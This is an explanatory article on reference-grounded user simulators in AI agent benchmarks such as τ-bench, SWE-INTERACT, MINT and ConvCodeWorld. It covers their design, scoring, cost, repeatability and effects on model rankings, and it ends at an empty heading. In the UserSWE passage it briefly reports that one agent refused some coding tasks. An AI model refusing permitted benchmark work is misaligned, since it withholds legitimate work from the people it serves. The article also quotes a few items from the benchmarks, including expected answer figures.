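# Reference-Grounded User Simulators in Agent Benchmarks: What Stable Simulated Feedback Gains and Loses

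## What is a reference-grounded user simulator?

A reference-grounded user simulator is a program that plays the user in a test of an AI agent, guided by a reference that the agent cannot see. An agent here is a language model that works towards a goal over several steps, calling tools such as a database search or a code editor and talking to a user. The reference determines what the simulated user wants or what counts as a correct result. It can be a worked solution, a set of written instructions or the record of a real session. The simulator is now usually a second language model.

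These simulators are part of agent benchmarks. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with automatic scoring, which lets researchers compare agents on the same work. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists customer service, software engineering, clinical diagnosis and social interaction among the fields where researchers now use language models as simulated users.

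### Why a benchmark needs a user

A test with fixed questions works well when each question contains everything needed to answer it. Most coding benchmarks take this form. They give the agent a full task description and run tests on the code it submits. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) argues that real coding assistance is different, because people start with a rough request, add constraints along the way and correct what has gone wrong. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn et al., 2024) made a similar complaint about tests of tool-using agents, which supplied all the information upfront. An agent that should ask a question before acting gains nothing by asking in such a test, because nobody is there to answer.

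Writing the user's lines in advance does not solve the problem, because the right second message depends on what the agent did after the first, and two agents rarely do the same thing. If a recorded user told one agent to stop editing the wrong file, the same line would mislead an agent that had found the right file. Wu and colleagues rule out word-for-word replay of logs for this reason. Research on search engines ran into a related difficulty. Its standard method, the Cranfield paradigm, scores a system against a fixed list of relevant results. *User Simulation in Practice* (Gohsen, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues, 2025) argues that this method suits conversational systems badly because they compose a new answer at every turn.

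So someone has to play the user live. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) tested whether this matters by removing the simulated user after the opening message, and scores dropped significantly across the models tested. The agents had been getting something from the conversation that the opening request did not contain.

### The interaction loop

The agent is the system under test. The simulated user states a request, answers questions and reacts to the work. The environment is whatever the agent can act on, such as a shop's order database or a code repository. An episode is one complete run of the agent and user on one task, and the task reward is the episode's automatic score. At each step, the agent either calls a tool to read or change the environment, or sends the simulated user a message and gets a reply. The episode ends when the user ends the conversation or the agent reaches its step limit.

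This tests conversation because the user has facts and preferences that the agent lacks and has to draw out. The agent often has information that the user lacks, too. A customer-service agent, for example, can read company rules and stock lists that the customer never sees. Builders can enforce this separation in software. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), the agent and the simulated user run in separate containers, which are sealed-off computing environments. The user's container holds the task instructions, and the simulated user can inspect the agent's files from there. The agent can only send messages back.

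### Three kinds of reference

"Reference-grounded" describes a design and is not a settled term. Researchers use several other names for the same or related ideas. Wu and colleagues call their simulator "anchored", and Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, write of a "private user blueprint". *SAGE* (2025) presents a "knowledge-grounded" simulator, but it uses the knowledge to make the simulated users of a particular business more realistic rather than to fix one correct outcome.

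The most revealing reference is a correct solution. *When Benchmarks Talk* (Pan, Shar and colleagues, 2025) gave the simulated user a complete programming problem and working code, and gave the agent a one-sentence summary. The simulated user could then criticise each attempt knowing the solution, but was told not to reveal it.

A full specification or goal description defines what the user wants and leaves the method to the agent. For example, a simulated customer might be told to exchange a lamp for a less bright one and given a ranking of acceptable power sources. The customer can tell whether an offer fits the request but has no list of the steps needed to fulfill it.

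The record of a real session establishes what one person wanted and when that person spoke up. Wu and colleagues built 109 tasks from 11,260 recorded coding sessions, extracting from each log the user's intents and the conditions that prompted each follow-up message. After each agent turn, their simulator either stays silent, which is the default, or sends one of four kinds of message: a question, a redirection, a new requirement or a request to check something external. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) also starts from recorded sessions but generates new replies from the user's intents, criteria and conditions. It describes SWE-Together, by contrast, as preserving the content and order of the recorded messages and deciding only when to send them. A simulator that follows the log closely stays close to what the person said, but it has less to draw on when a new agent asks something that person never had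 to answer.

### How τ-bench works

τ-bench is the clearest case of a specification used as a reference, and it deserves some detail because Zhou and colleagues, Jain and Sandhu and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) all study simulated users on it or its successors. Yao and colleagues, at the company Sierra, set its 165 tasks in customer service, 115 at an online shop and 50 at an airline. The shop has a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, a set of tools for reading and changing it, and a written policy. Under the policy the agent must confirm the customer's identity, must get an explicit yes before changing an order, and may make only one exchange per delivered order.

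The simulated customer, originally GPT-4, receives a private instruction and the conversation so far, but cannot see the agent's tool calls. Under one instruction, it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, Davis prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know how much each would save.

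Scoring happens after the conversation ends. The reward is a product of two checks, each worth 0 or 1:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

The first term is 1 if the final database matches the expected one exactly. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information. For Davis, the agent succeeds if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle and its messages include the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The wording and order of the conversation don't otherwise affect the reward. Yao and colleagues concede that a reward of 1 does not prove good service, since an agent could break the policy by processing the return without asking for confirmation and still pass. Zhou and colleagues report that later audits found problems in this version's tasks and reward.

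The database check only works if each instruction leads to a single correct outcome. If the simulated customer might choose either of two payment cards, two equally good conversations could produce different databases. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote each instruction, tested it with a GPT-4 Turbo agent, read the result and revised the wording, repeating the process until they found no ambiguity. Much of the simulated customer's decisiveness comes from these revisions.

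A stable customer also lets researchers measure consistency. Since the task and the starting database are identical on every run, repeated runs differ only through the random sampling of the two models' words. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure, pass^k, for the chance that an agent succeeds on all of *k* runs of the same task. If it succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the estimate for that task is

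$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over all tasks. Three successes in four runs give 0.75 for *k* = 1 but only 0.5 for *k* = 2. In the 2024 experiments GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks on average, while its pass^8 was below 25%.

### One retail episode

In another instruction, the simulated user is Yusuf Rossi, who wants to exchange a mechanical keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no clicky, full-size keyboard with RGB lighting is available, Rossi will take one with no backlight. Rossi is also detail-oriented and wants everything settled in one go.

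The simulated Rossi opens by mentioning "a couple of exchanges". The agent asks for an email address, which the instruction doesn't include, so the model playing Rossi improvises. It declines to share an email in chat and offers a name and postcode, which the agent accepts. (In another published episode, the simulated customer made up an email address, and the lookup failed.) Asked which items to exchange, Rossi describes only the keyboard. The agent finds two clicky full-size models in stock, one with white lighting at $244.91 and one with no backlight at $269.16. Rossi picks the unlit one, as the reference requires, and confirms, though a real shopper might well have taken the cheaper keyboard with a light.

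The agent then processes an exchange for the keyboard alone, which changes the order's status. When Rossi brings up the thermostat, the tool returns an error because the shop allows only one exchange per order. The agent hands the case to human staff. The episode fails because the expected database has both items in a single exchange.

Yao and colleagues class this as a wrong decision by the agent, and the policy supports that judgment because it requires the agent to collect every item first and remind the customer to check the list. Rossi's opening line was also a fair hint. Still, the agent would probably have avoided the mistake if the simulated user had named both items when asked, as the instruction to settle everything in one go arguably required. Even with a fixed reference, the simulator controls when each piece of information is revealed, and that timing can influence the score.

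### When the user can act

In τ-bench the customer can only talk, but a person calling technical support has to restart the device or change a setting. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds a telecom domain with "dual control". The agent has tools for the company's customer records, and the simulated user has 30 tools for a mock phone, including one that toggles airplane mode. Formally, the two are players in a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process. They share one world, each observes only part of it, and only one acts at a time.

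Tools let the user model look at the mock phone when the agent asks what the status bar shows, whereas a purely verbal simulator would have to make something up or rely on a long instruction. Barres and colleagues found simulated-user errors in 16% of the telecom conversations they checked and 40% of those from the older retail domain, with critical errors in 6% and 12% respectively. The domains differ in other ways too, so tools may not explain the whole gap. Researchers can also remove the user and give the agent every tool, which separates the difficulty of solving the problem from the difficulty of talking someone else through it. Average success was around 20% lower when agents had to guide a user than when they worked alone.

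### Older simulators

Simulated users are much older than language models. Gohsen and colleagues trace simulation in search research to the 1960s. Builders of spoken dialogue systems adopted it in the 1990s because learning a good strategy by trial and error takes more conversations than people can supply. *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) describes a 1997 model that chose each user action from the system's previous action alone. Such a user could say it was flying from New York and, a moment later, that it was going to New York. Later designs fixed a goal for the whole dialogue. The simulator in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues) paired a goal, such as finding the phone number of a central bar that serves beer, with a stack of things still to say. If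 the system offered a wine bar, the simulator put a correction on top of the stack. The goal, which the dialogue system could not see, was in effect a reference. Rule-based simulators needed hand-written rules for each domain, and the neural ones that followed needed large annotated datasets. Prompted language models removed much of that work, though *Reliable LLM-based User Simulator for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2024) lists hallucination, repetition and unfinished goals among their faults.

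### Playing the user and grading the agent

A simulated user can produce the user's side of the conversation, and it can judge how well the agent did. Zhou and colleagues treat these as separate jobs. In τ-bench, the simulated user only converses, and a database check grades the agent. Wu and colleagues likewise leave correctness to a separate judge model with a fixed list of criteria. The distinction is slightly less clear when the simulated user gives feedback. The simulated user of Pan and colleagues assesses the agent's code by telling it what is wrong, but test cases alone determine the score. A model may be good at one job and poor at the other, so evidence about how well it converses does not show how well it judges.

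There are also two standards for the conversation itself. Instruction adherence is how well the simulator carries out the role that the benchmark wrote for it. Realism is how closely its behaviour, and its effect on the agent, match those of people. Jain and Sandhu measure adherence and say that they do not measure realism. In one of their telecom episodes, the simulated user begins by volunteering a name and phone number. A real caller might do that, but the benchmark tells every simulated user to wait for the agent's questions, so it is a breach of instructions and removes a step that the task was meant to test. A simulator can also follow its instructions without being realistic. Rossi's choice of the more expensive, unlit keyboard was perfect adherence, whatever most shoppers would have done, and Zhou and colleagues found simulated customers more cooperative than human ones on the same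 tasks.

Researchers sometimes present evidence that a simulator keeps to its role as if it showed that the simulator behaves like a real user. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* considers whether its simulator can stand in for real-world users, and reports that human raters gave the simulator perfect marks for faithfulness, adherence to the goal and adherence to the environment in 97.5% of dialogues. Those marks are good evidence that the simulator kept to its role. Only a comparison with developers can show whether a developer with the same bug would have written similar messages.

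## How does a hidden reference become feedback?

The reference reaches the agent only through what the simulated user writes. A benchmark builder therefore has to remove information from the agent's task, put it in the simulator's prompt, and set rules for how the simulator passes it back to the agent. Pan and colleagues did this for coding problems in a few simple steps, so their benchmark is a good worked example.

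### From a full problem to one sentence

The problems came from three existing benchmarks. APPS supplied 400 programming puzzles, LiveCodeBench another 70, and ClassEval 75 exercises in completing a Python class. Each problem had a long description and a set of tests. Anthropic's Sonnet-3.5 cut each puzzle's description to one sentence and left out any code or variable names. For the ClassEval exercises, it shortened the description of each method.

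The agent worked from the short version of the problem. Sonnet-3.5 also played the user, who had the full problem and its solution. The prompt described the user as an expert programmer whose coding assistant needed help. LiveCodeBench doesn't supply solutions, so the researchers let Sonnet-3.5 try each problem twice and kept only the problems it solved.

Each episode then runs as a loop:

1. The agent writes a program.
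2. The benchmark runs the tests and ends the episode if they all pass.
3. If any test fails, the simulated user reads the program and writes feedback.
4. The agent gets its last program and the feedback, and tries again.

The loop lasts at most five rounds. The agent sees nothing from earlier rounds, so it loses any detail it didn't build into the program unless the simulated user repeats it. The prompt also lets the agent ignore feedback that seems unhelpful. Because test results determine when the loop stops, the simulated user has little chance to talk an agent out of a program that already works, whereas a person without a complete set of tests could easily do so.

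### The airline-lunch problem

In one APPS puzzle, the task is to calculate how long a passenger in a given seat waits for lunch while two flight attendants serve a plane. The full description specifies how fast they serve, which rows they take in which order, and the order of seats within a row. The one-sentence version mentions two attendants moving from front to back in a "serving pattern" but doesn't describe the pattern, so even an agent that programs well can't work out the answer from it.

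Pan and colleagues wrote four sets of instructions for the simulated user, drawing on earlier research into how developers correct coding assistants. Each episode uses one set throughout.

- **Sentence:** one sentence of criticism, up to 50 words. For the lunch problem, the simulated user points out that the program ignores the seat order f-e-d-a-b-c.
- **Paragraph:** up to 100 words. Here the simulated user explains that both attendants serve at once, and suggests counting complete blocks of four rows before handling the remainder.
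- **Code feedback:** a quotation of the faulty line, with a corrected one. The published example removes a function's input for the number of attendants, since there are always two.
- **Query rephrasing:** a new version of the short question, with missing details added but no extra length. The new question puts the attendants at rows 1 and 3, moves them forward two rows at a time and gives a seat order.

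These messages differ considerably in how much they reveal. The sentence supplies one missing fact, while the paragraph supplies much of the method. The code correction is tidy but omits the serving pattern. The prompt forbids copying code in the first two styles, but code feedback requires the simulated user to write replacement lines, so that format necessarily leaks some of the answer.

The rephrased question also contains a mistake. An attendant who starts at row 1 and moves forward two rows arrives at row 3, which the other attendant has just served. The seat order is also suspect, since it runs from c to a on the left side of the plane, while the one-sentence feedback gives a to c. The simulated user got details wrong even though it had the full problem and its solution. Such mistakes may matter less than expected, since agents often improved even after feedback that misjudged their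 programs.

### What the feedback was worth

The score is the share of test cases that a program passes. These are the averages over the ten models that Pan and colleagues tested:

| Setting | APPS | LiveCodeBench | ClassEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full description, one attempt | 0.335 | 0.699 | 0.714 |
| Short description, self-critique | 0.034 | 0.274 | 0.483 |
| Short description, sentence | 0.271 | 0.611 | 0.642 |
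| Short description, paragraph | 0.381 | 0.655 | 0.679 |
| Short description, code feedback | 0.428 | 0.631 | 0.759 |
| Short description, query rephrasing | 0.289 | 0.183 | 0.693 |

In the self-critique setting, the agent criticised its own work for five rounds using only the short description. It had as many attempts as in the feedback settings, so the rise from 0.034 to 0.428 on APPS came from the simulated user's information rather than from extra attempts.

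The cases where feedback beat the full description are harder to interpret. Pan and colleagues suggest that the simulated user gave general programming guidance as well as the missing details. That may be right, but the agent with the full description had one attempt and the others had up to five. A fair comparison would give the agent with the full description five rounds as well.

Query rephrasing did worse on LiveCodeBench than having no user. The researchers' explanation is that models had seen the older APPS puzzles in training and could sometimes recognise the original from a rephrased question, whereas most LiveCodeBench problems were too new to have been in the training data. If so, part of what looks like successful communication on APPS was models remembering the puzzles.

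One model also distorts the ClassEval averages. Reka scored 0.670 with the full description but about 0.1 with sentence, paragraph or code feedback. This looks more like trouble handling the prompt than poor programming. Without Reka, the average for paragraph feedback rises from 0.68 to 0.74 and passes the average for the full description.

The researchers also compared successive versions of each program. Weaker models such as Gemma-7B often responded to the feedback by changing a lot of text without fixing the code, so the same tests passed as before. Stronger models could make a small edit with a large effect.

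### How the rankings moved

Feedback did not help every model equally, so the ranking from a benchmark without a user can differ from the ranking with one. On the harder APPS puzzles, DeepSeek-V3 ranked first with the full description (0.616) but fifth with paragraph feedback (0.512). Gemma-2-27B rose from fifth to third. In general, the strongest models stayed near the top and the weaker ones changed rank more.

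Pan and colleagues measured these changes with a normalised version of Spearman's footrule, which adds up how many places each model moved. For an even number of models *n*, the distance between two rankings is

$$\tilde{F} = \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\sigma_A(i) - \sigma_B(i)\right|$$

where σ_A(i) is model *i*'s place in the first ranking and σ_B(i) its place in the second. Identical rankings give 0 and exactly reversed ones give 1. Suppose that the first and third of ten models trade places and the rest stay put. Each has moved two places, so the sum is 4 and the distance is 4/50, or 0.08. Two random orderings of ten models are 0.73 apart on average.

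The published distances between the full-description ranking and the feedback rankings run from 0.044 to 0.356, with most between 0.2 and 0.3. Rankings therefore moved noticeably but stayed much closer to the original than random rankings would be. The exact values are a little doubtful, because for ten models the formula can only produce multiples of 0.04, and the published figures aren't. The measure also doesn't account for the size of the gaps between models' scores. On LiveCodeBench, paragraph feedback put Qwen2.5-Coder-32B ahead of GPT-4o by 0.747 to 0.745, a difference far too small to trust on 70 problems.

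The ten models are now very old, and their scores are not useful for judging current agents. The design and the finding about rankings have held up better. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *UserSWE*, ran eleven recent agents on 72 bug-fixing tasks and counted how many each had solved after every turn. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 31.9% in one turn and GPT-6-Astra only 12.5%, but by the eighth turn GPT-6-Astra led with 81.9%. It was only one task ahead of each of the two runners-up, so the disappearance of Fable's early lead is the firmer result, even though Fable refused some tasks and each refusal counted as a failure.

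*UserSWE* uses the correct solution before the episode begins. A model uses the bug report and the solution to write a fixed pool of symptoms and of right and wrong guesses about the cause. The builders reject the task if they can't remove all the names that appear only in the solution from the pool. The simulated user later picks from this pool, so it has the same symptoms and guesses to offer every agent.

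### From puzzles to whole repositories

Several other designs give the solution to the model that talks to the agent. *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks* (Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues) uses an "interviewer" that knows the solution and gives minimal, targeted hints. *ConvCodeWorld* combines kinds of feedback into nine scenarios. *SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026), *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) and *SWE-INTERACT* apply the idea to real code repositories, where the agent can explore files, run commands and ask questions. They differ in what the simulator receives, what it may say and what ends the episode.

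| Benchmark | The simulator receives | It may say | The episode ends when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Full problem, solution, latest program | One type of feedback, without the full solution | All tests pass, or after five rounds |
| Brehme and colleagues | Bug report, solution, agent's reply and code changes | The next subtask, a correction or an answer, in an assigned role | The simulator returns "done", or at a turn limit |
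| *SWE-INTERACT* | Full instructions and access to the agent's files | A vague opening, then one correction at a time | The agent submits, normally after the user approves |
| King and Flanigan | Full bug report and the conversation | Answers to what the agent asks | The agent finishes, or after 100 steps |

**SWE-DIVE** stays closest to the original design and adds a second model, the validator, which checks the simulator's output. On the first turn, the simulator drafts a list of subtasks and an opening request. The validator checks that the list covers every necessary step and that each message fits the bug report, the list and the simulator's role. If a check fails, the validator gives a reason and the simulator tries again. None of the listed checks covers whether a message gives away the solution.

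The roles come from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions in which users pushed back against the agent in nearly half of turns. An Expert Nitpicker makes small, precise corrections, a Vague Requester leaves most decisions to the agent, and a Mind Changer reverses earlier decisions. The reference limits how much the Mind Changer can change. In the published example, it abandons one way of fixing the bug for another but still wants the same bug fixed, because the tests haven't changed.

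So far Brehme and colleagues have run a pilot on 11 tasks with one fairly weak agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It solved four tasks with the Nitpicker, four with the Mind Changer and three with the Vague Requester, compared with three when it worked alone from the full report. It broke something that had worked before in four or five runs with each role, up from two when it worked alone. The pilot is too small to rank the roles, but the extra breakages are worth following up.

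The simulated user in **SWE-INTERACT** doesn't see the hidden tests and usually has no solution to compare against, so it has to check the agent's work against the instructions. Each time the agent sends a message, the simulated user gets a snapshot of the changes, which it can explore with commands such as grep and git, but it can't edit code or run tests. Before approving, it looks for any requirement that neither the code nor the conversation has covered and asks for that next. If the instructions don't settle a question, it leaves the choice to the agent.

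Agents did much worse under these conditions. Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the 75 tasks when it got all the instructions at once and 26.7% when it got them through the simulated user. GPT 5.5 fell by about as much, but Sonnet 4.6 barely changed and rose from last of five agents to third. *SWE-INTERACT* attributes the drop to the difficulty of discovering a user's goals step by step.

A second experiment complicates that explanation. The researchers replaced the simulated user with a plainer one that gave the requirements when asked and, in a published example, gave the full specification in its first message. Opus 4.8 still solved only 29.3%, compared with 22.7% for the usual simulated user played by the same model. About three-quarters of the loss occurred even with the more forthcoming user. Something about receiving the task through a conversation made the agents do worse, even when they didn't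 have to wait long for the details.

Some runs failed because the simulated user left out information the agent needed. In an audit of 287 failed runs, GPT 5.5 assigned one or more causes to each failure, and about 12% of those causes were requirements the simulated user never mentioned. In one task, the hidden tests called a function with one argument and expected the second to have a default value. The simulated user asked for a function with two arguments but didn't mention the default, so the agent failed for reasons outside its control. Requirements the agent forgot and ordinary programming mistakes were more common, each making up about a third of the causes.

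The choice of model for the simulated user also affected the results. With Opus 4.8 as the agent, GPT 5.5 inspected the agent's files about 90 times per episode, while Opus 4.7 inspected them about 19 times. The agent solved 30.7% of tasks with GPT 5.5 as the user and 22.7% with Opus 4.7. Each figure comes from one run of 75 tasks, so the gap is only six tasks, but it fits the idea that closer inspection produces more useful feedback.

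Dialogue SWE-Bench gives the simulator less information. King and Flanigan withhold the solution, the tests and the code. They also leave out comments on the bug report because the comments could contain the answer. The simulated user can still say what should happen, but it can review the agent's code only if the agent pastes it into the conversation.

Every agent receives the same opening message. A language model turns the title of the bug report into a short request, and a second prompt strips out details that would let the agent skip the conversation. A person then checks the result and edits it if needed, as happened with about 13% of the requests. Keeping this message constant removes one source of variation between runs, since a simulated user that improvised its opening might tell one agent much more than another.

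After that, the simulated user answers the agent's questions using the report and volunteers nothing. It supplies a complete error log if asked for one, admits when it doesn't know an answer, and may skip some questions if the agent sends too many. The same model then checks each draft reply for 11 kinds of violation, such as claiming to have run code, and rewrites it if necessary. Without this step, the share of conversations that human raters found faultless fell from 97.5% to 82.5%.

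Under these rules, the feedback depends heavily on the agent's questions. In one episode, two agents worked on a bug involving an input to a function in Django, a web framework, and the simulated user had the same reference for both. The first agent asked which types of input the function should accept, was told it could assume a set, and wrote code that did so without checking. The second proposed converting other types into sets. The simulated user replied that the code should assume a set and raise an error otherwise, and with that extra detail the second agent solved the task.

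When King and Flanigan cut off the replies, some models' success rates fell much more than others'. On a sample of 50 problems, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 68% to 40% and GPT-5's from 58% to 44%. GPT-5-mini did better than GPT-5 when it could ask questions and slightly worse when it couldn't, but with only 50 problems, both differences could be due to chance.

### What the reference adds

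A simulated user that only answers questions needs information about what the user wants. Criticising an attempt is harder because the simulator must also determine whether the code would do what the user wants. A correct solution to compare with the attempt makes this easier, so the simulator can assess code that it might not be able to write.

For automatic grading, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likewise recommends giving a model a reference answer when it may lack reliable knowledge of the subject. References also help human graders. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two raters graded answers to legal questions using the official answers and the relevant documents. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. According to the paper, the grading required no specialist legal training. However, grading finished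 answers as right or wrong is easier than telling a programmer what to fix.

The coding experiments offer some direct evidence. When Pan and colleagues used the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user, its feedback still raised Sonnet-3.5's score on the harder APPS puzzles above what self-critique achieved. GPT-4o-mini was given both the full problem and the solution, so the result doesn't show how much the solution contributed. LiveCodeBench provides little evidence on that question, because Sonnet-3.5 wrote the reference solutions itself and so could clearly produce the work it was judging.

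A simulator that has the reference solution can still fail to recognise it in an agent's code. In one SWE-DIVE episode, the agent was fixing a bug in Astropy, a library for astronomers, while the simulator played the Vague Requester. The agent's first edit appears to be the same one-line fix that had solved the task when it worked alone. The simulator had the reference solution and a list of the agent's changes, yet it replied that the edit might only help with simple cases and asked for something that covered every combination. The validator let the message through. The agent then rewrote much of the module and broke 10 of the 13 tests that had been passing. Brehme and colleagues attribute the damage to the simulated user's open-ended requests, but questioning the edit at all was a mistake that the reference should have prevented.

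## Why use a language model instead of people?

A programmer who knew Astropy might have recognised the agent's one-line fix and approved it. Benchmark builders still usually choose a model to play the user. They say a model costs much less than a person, can play the same role again next month, and applies the same standard to every agent. They also say a strong model with access to the reference can give more competent feedback than many people could.

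Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) made an early case for using a language model instead of people, in a benchmark called MINT. Its 586 tasks include maths and knowledge questions, short programs to write, and chores in a text-based simulated home. The agent has five turns, in which it can run Python code or propose a solution, and it can propose at most two solutions. A "lazy" user only tells the agent when a proposed solution is wrong. In the other setup, GPT-4 plays a patient teacher and comments after every turn. Compared with the lazy user, the teacher raised the success rates of the 20 models tested by 1.7 to 17.2 percentage points.

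To compare GPT-4's feedback with human feedback, the researchers cut off 113 episodes at a random turn. Two people wrote the next piece of feedback, each for a different set of episodes, and two others compared it with what GPT-4 had written at that point. The second pair rated GPT-4's feedback more helpful in 54.9% of cases, the human feedback more helpful in 8.8%, and the two equal in the rest. GPT-3.5 then continued each episode, succeeding in 32.7% with the human feedback and 33.6% with GPT-4's, a difference of one episode.

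This is good evidence that GPT-4 could match a hired adviser. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 could stand in for a user, because the people writing the feedback were commenting on somebody else's problem and had no goal of their own. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may not cover everything a real user would say, especially on tasks that involve human values.

### Cost

The annotators took an average of 96 seconds to write one piece of feedback. At $33.82 an hour, the average US private-sector wage at the time, 100 pieces cost about $90. Testing one agent on all of MINT with GPT-4 as the user cost about $100, which Wang and colleagues estimated was roughly 7% of the cost of hiring people. At that ratio, hiring people would cost about $1,400 per agent, or nearly $29,000 for the 20 models.

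*ConvCodeWorld*, which gives agents up to ten rounds of feedback on 1,140 programming problems, reports a larger saving. Its weakest agent, CodeLlama-7B, needed 15,905 pieces of feedback. GPT-4o wrote them for $215, about 1.5% of the estimated $14,792 that people would have cost. At 96 seconds per piece, one person would have needed more than 400 hours to write them.

Both estimates depend on the same figure of 96 seconds, which came from two people working on MINT's tasks. Explaining the faults in a longer program probably takes more time, and an expert programmer earns more than the average wage, so the saving on coding feedback may be larger. However, neither estimate includes the human work that simulation still needs, such as rewriting each τ-bench instruction until it led to a single outcome.

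Simulated feedback is cheaper than human feedback even without a strong model or a reference. A weaker model usually costs less, and a fixed sentence such as "Your answer is wrong" costs almost nothing. People are still affordable for an occasional check. Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people, but still recommend simulators for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons between models.

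### Repeatability

Wang and colleagues also argue that human feedback is hard to reproduce because people apply inconsistent standards. This is plausible, and inconsistent feedback would add noise to the scores, but their study didn't measure how consistent the feedback was. The two annotators never wrote feedback on the same episode, so nobody could check whether they would have given the same advice.

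A simulated user is repeatable only if the builder keeps its prompt, reference, sampling settings and model version fixed. The model version is the hardest to keep fixed, because the model usually belongs to another company. MINT used gpt-4-0613, and ConvCodeWorld used gpt-4o-2024-05-13. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for both. After a shutdown, researchers can't rerun the benchmark with its original simulated user through the company's standard service. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work alongside people, came out in July with GPT-4.1 as its default user. In October, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027.

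Replacing the user can change the scores. *Lost in Simulation* found that agents' success rates on τ-bench's retail tasks varied by up to nine points depending on which model played the customer. If a builder has to replace the user, old agents need retesting before anyone can compare them with new ones.

An open-weight model avoids this problem because researchers can store a copy and run it themselves. *ConvCodeWorld* found that Llama-3.1-70B, which is open-weight, could replace GPT-4o as a source of expert feedback. Builders can also check whether a conclusion holds when a different model plays the user. *HAS-Bench* tried four models as the user on 60 tasks, keeping the agent, tasks and judge the same. GPT-4.1, as the agent, did better in conversation with each of the four than it did alone, so the benefit of having a user doesn't depend on one version of one model, even if the exact score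 does.

### Replaying stored feedback

Storing the feedback makes it completely repeatable. ConvCodeWorld has a static version, ConvCodeBench, which does this.

The live version has nine feedback settings, which combine three options for test results (none, the first three tests or all the tests) with three for comments (none, a novice's or an expert's). The agent receives compiler errors in every setting. GPT-4o plays both the novice and the expert. The expert compares the agent's program with the reference code, while the novice mostly restates the error messages and guesses at the cause.

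In the live version, an agent *M* uses the problem *x*, its current program and the feedback on that program to write the next one:

$$C^{M}_{t+1} = M(x;\ C^{M}_{t};\ \Omega^{M}_{t})$$

Here *C* is the program, Ω is the feedback and *t* is the turn. ConvCodeBench takes the program and the feedback from a stored conversation with another agent, *R*:

$$C^{M}_{t+1} = M(x;\ C^{R}_{t};\ \Omega^{R}_{t})$$

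The new agent sees *R*'s program and GPT-4o's comments on it, and tries to write a better version. On the next turn it gets *R*'s next program rather than its own. The comments always fit the code because the benchmark replays both. The turns don't depend on what the new agent did earlier, so researchers can run them all at once without paying for a user model.

The choice of *R* strongly affects scores. With all the tests and expert comments, GPT-4 had solved 92.5% of the problems by the last turn, which left other agents little to fix. When *ConvCodeWorld* used GPT-4's logs, CodeLlama-7B scored 93.6% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 94.6%, compared with live scores of 55.2% and 91.8%. The researchers chose CodeLlama-7B as *R* because its programs still needed work after many turns.

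With CodeLlama-7B's logs, the static rankings were close to the live ones. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.82 and 0.99 depending on the feedback setting. But the agents ranged from small open models to GPT-4o, and a ranking is easy to preserve when agents differ that much in ability. The order of the three OpenAI agents reversed. With the fullest feedback, GPT-4 came first in the live version with 92.5%, ahead of GPT-4 Turbo with 88.5% and GPT-4o with 86.2%. In the static version, they scored 83.1%, 84.2% and 84.7%.

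A stored log is useful for separating strong agents from weak ones, but it can mislead someone choosing between agents of similar ability. It doesn't test whether an agent can use criticism of its own work. It also can't answer the agent's questions, so it wouldn't work for a benchmark like τ-bench.

### One standard for every agent

If the same model plays the user for every agent, no agent gets a stricter reviewer by chance. A fixed script would also prevent this. But the same simulated user can still help some agents more than others.

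*ConvCodeWorld* had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B each play both agent and expert, with one round of feedback. When GPT-4o was the expert, Llama solved 65.1% of the problems and GPT-4o solved 64.2%, a gap of only about ten problems. When Llama was the expert, GPT-4o solved 65.8% and Llama solved 62.1%, a gap of about 42 problems. Each agent did better with the other model's feedback than with its own, so the choice of expert determined which agent came first.

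MINT shows a related effect. GPT-4's comments raised GPT-3.5's success rate from about 36% to 51%. When GPT-4 was both agent and teacher, the agent's success rate fell from 69.5% to 68.8%. The teacher had no reference in these runs, so it had no information that the GPT-4 agent lacked. MINT's measure of an agent's ability to use feedback partly reflects how much better the teacher is at the task than the agent.

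A reference gives a simulated user a standard that doesn't depend on the model's own ability, provided the model follows it. The evidence comes from research on grading. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found that models given the correct answer could accurately judge answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped the correct answers for different ones and found that models often failed to grade by a reference that contradicted what they knew. Those references were deliberately strange, and the researchers don't claim that the result extends to dialogue, but a simulated user might also depart from a reference that asks for something unusual.

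### A competent user

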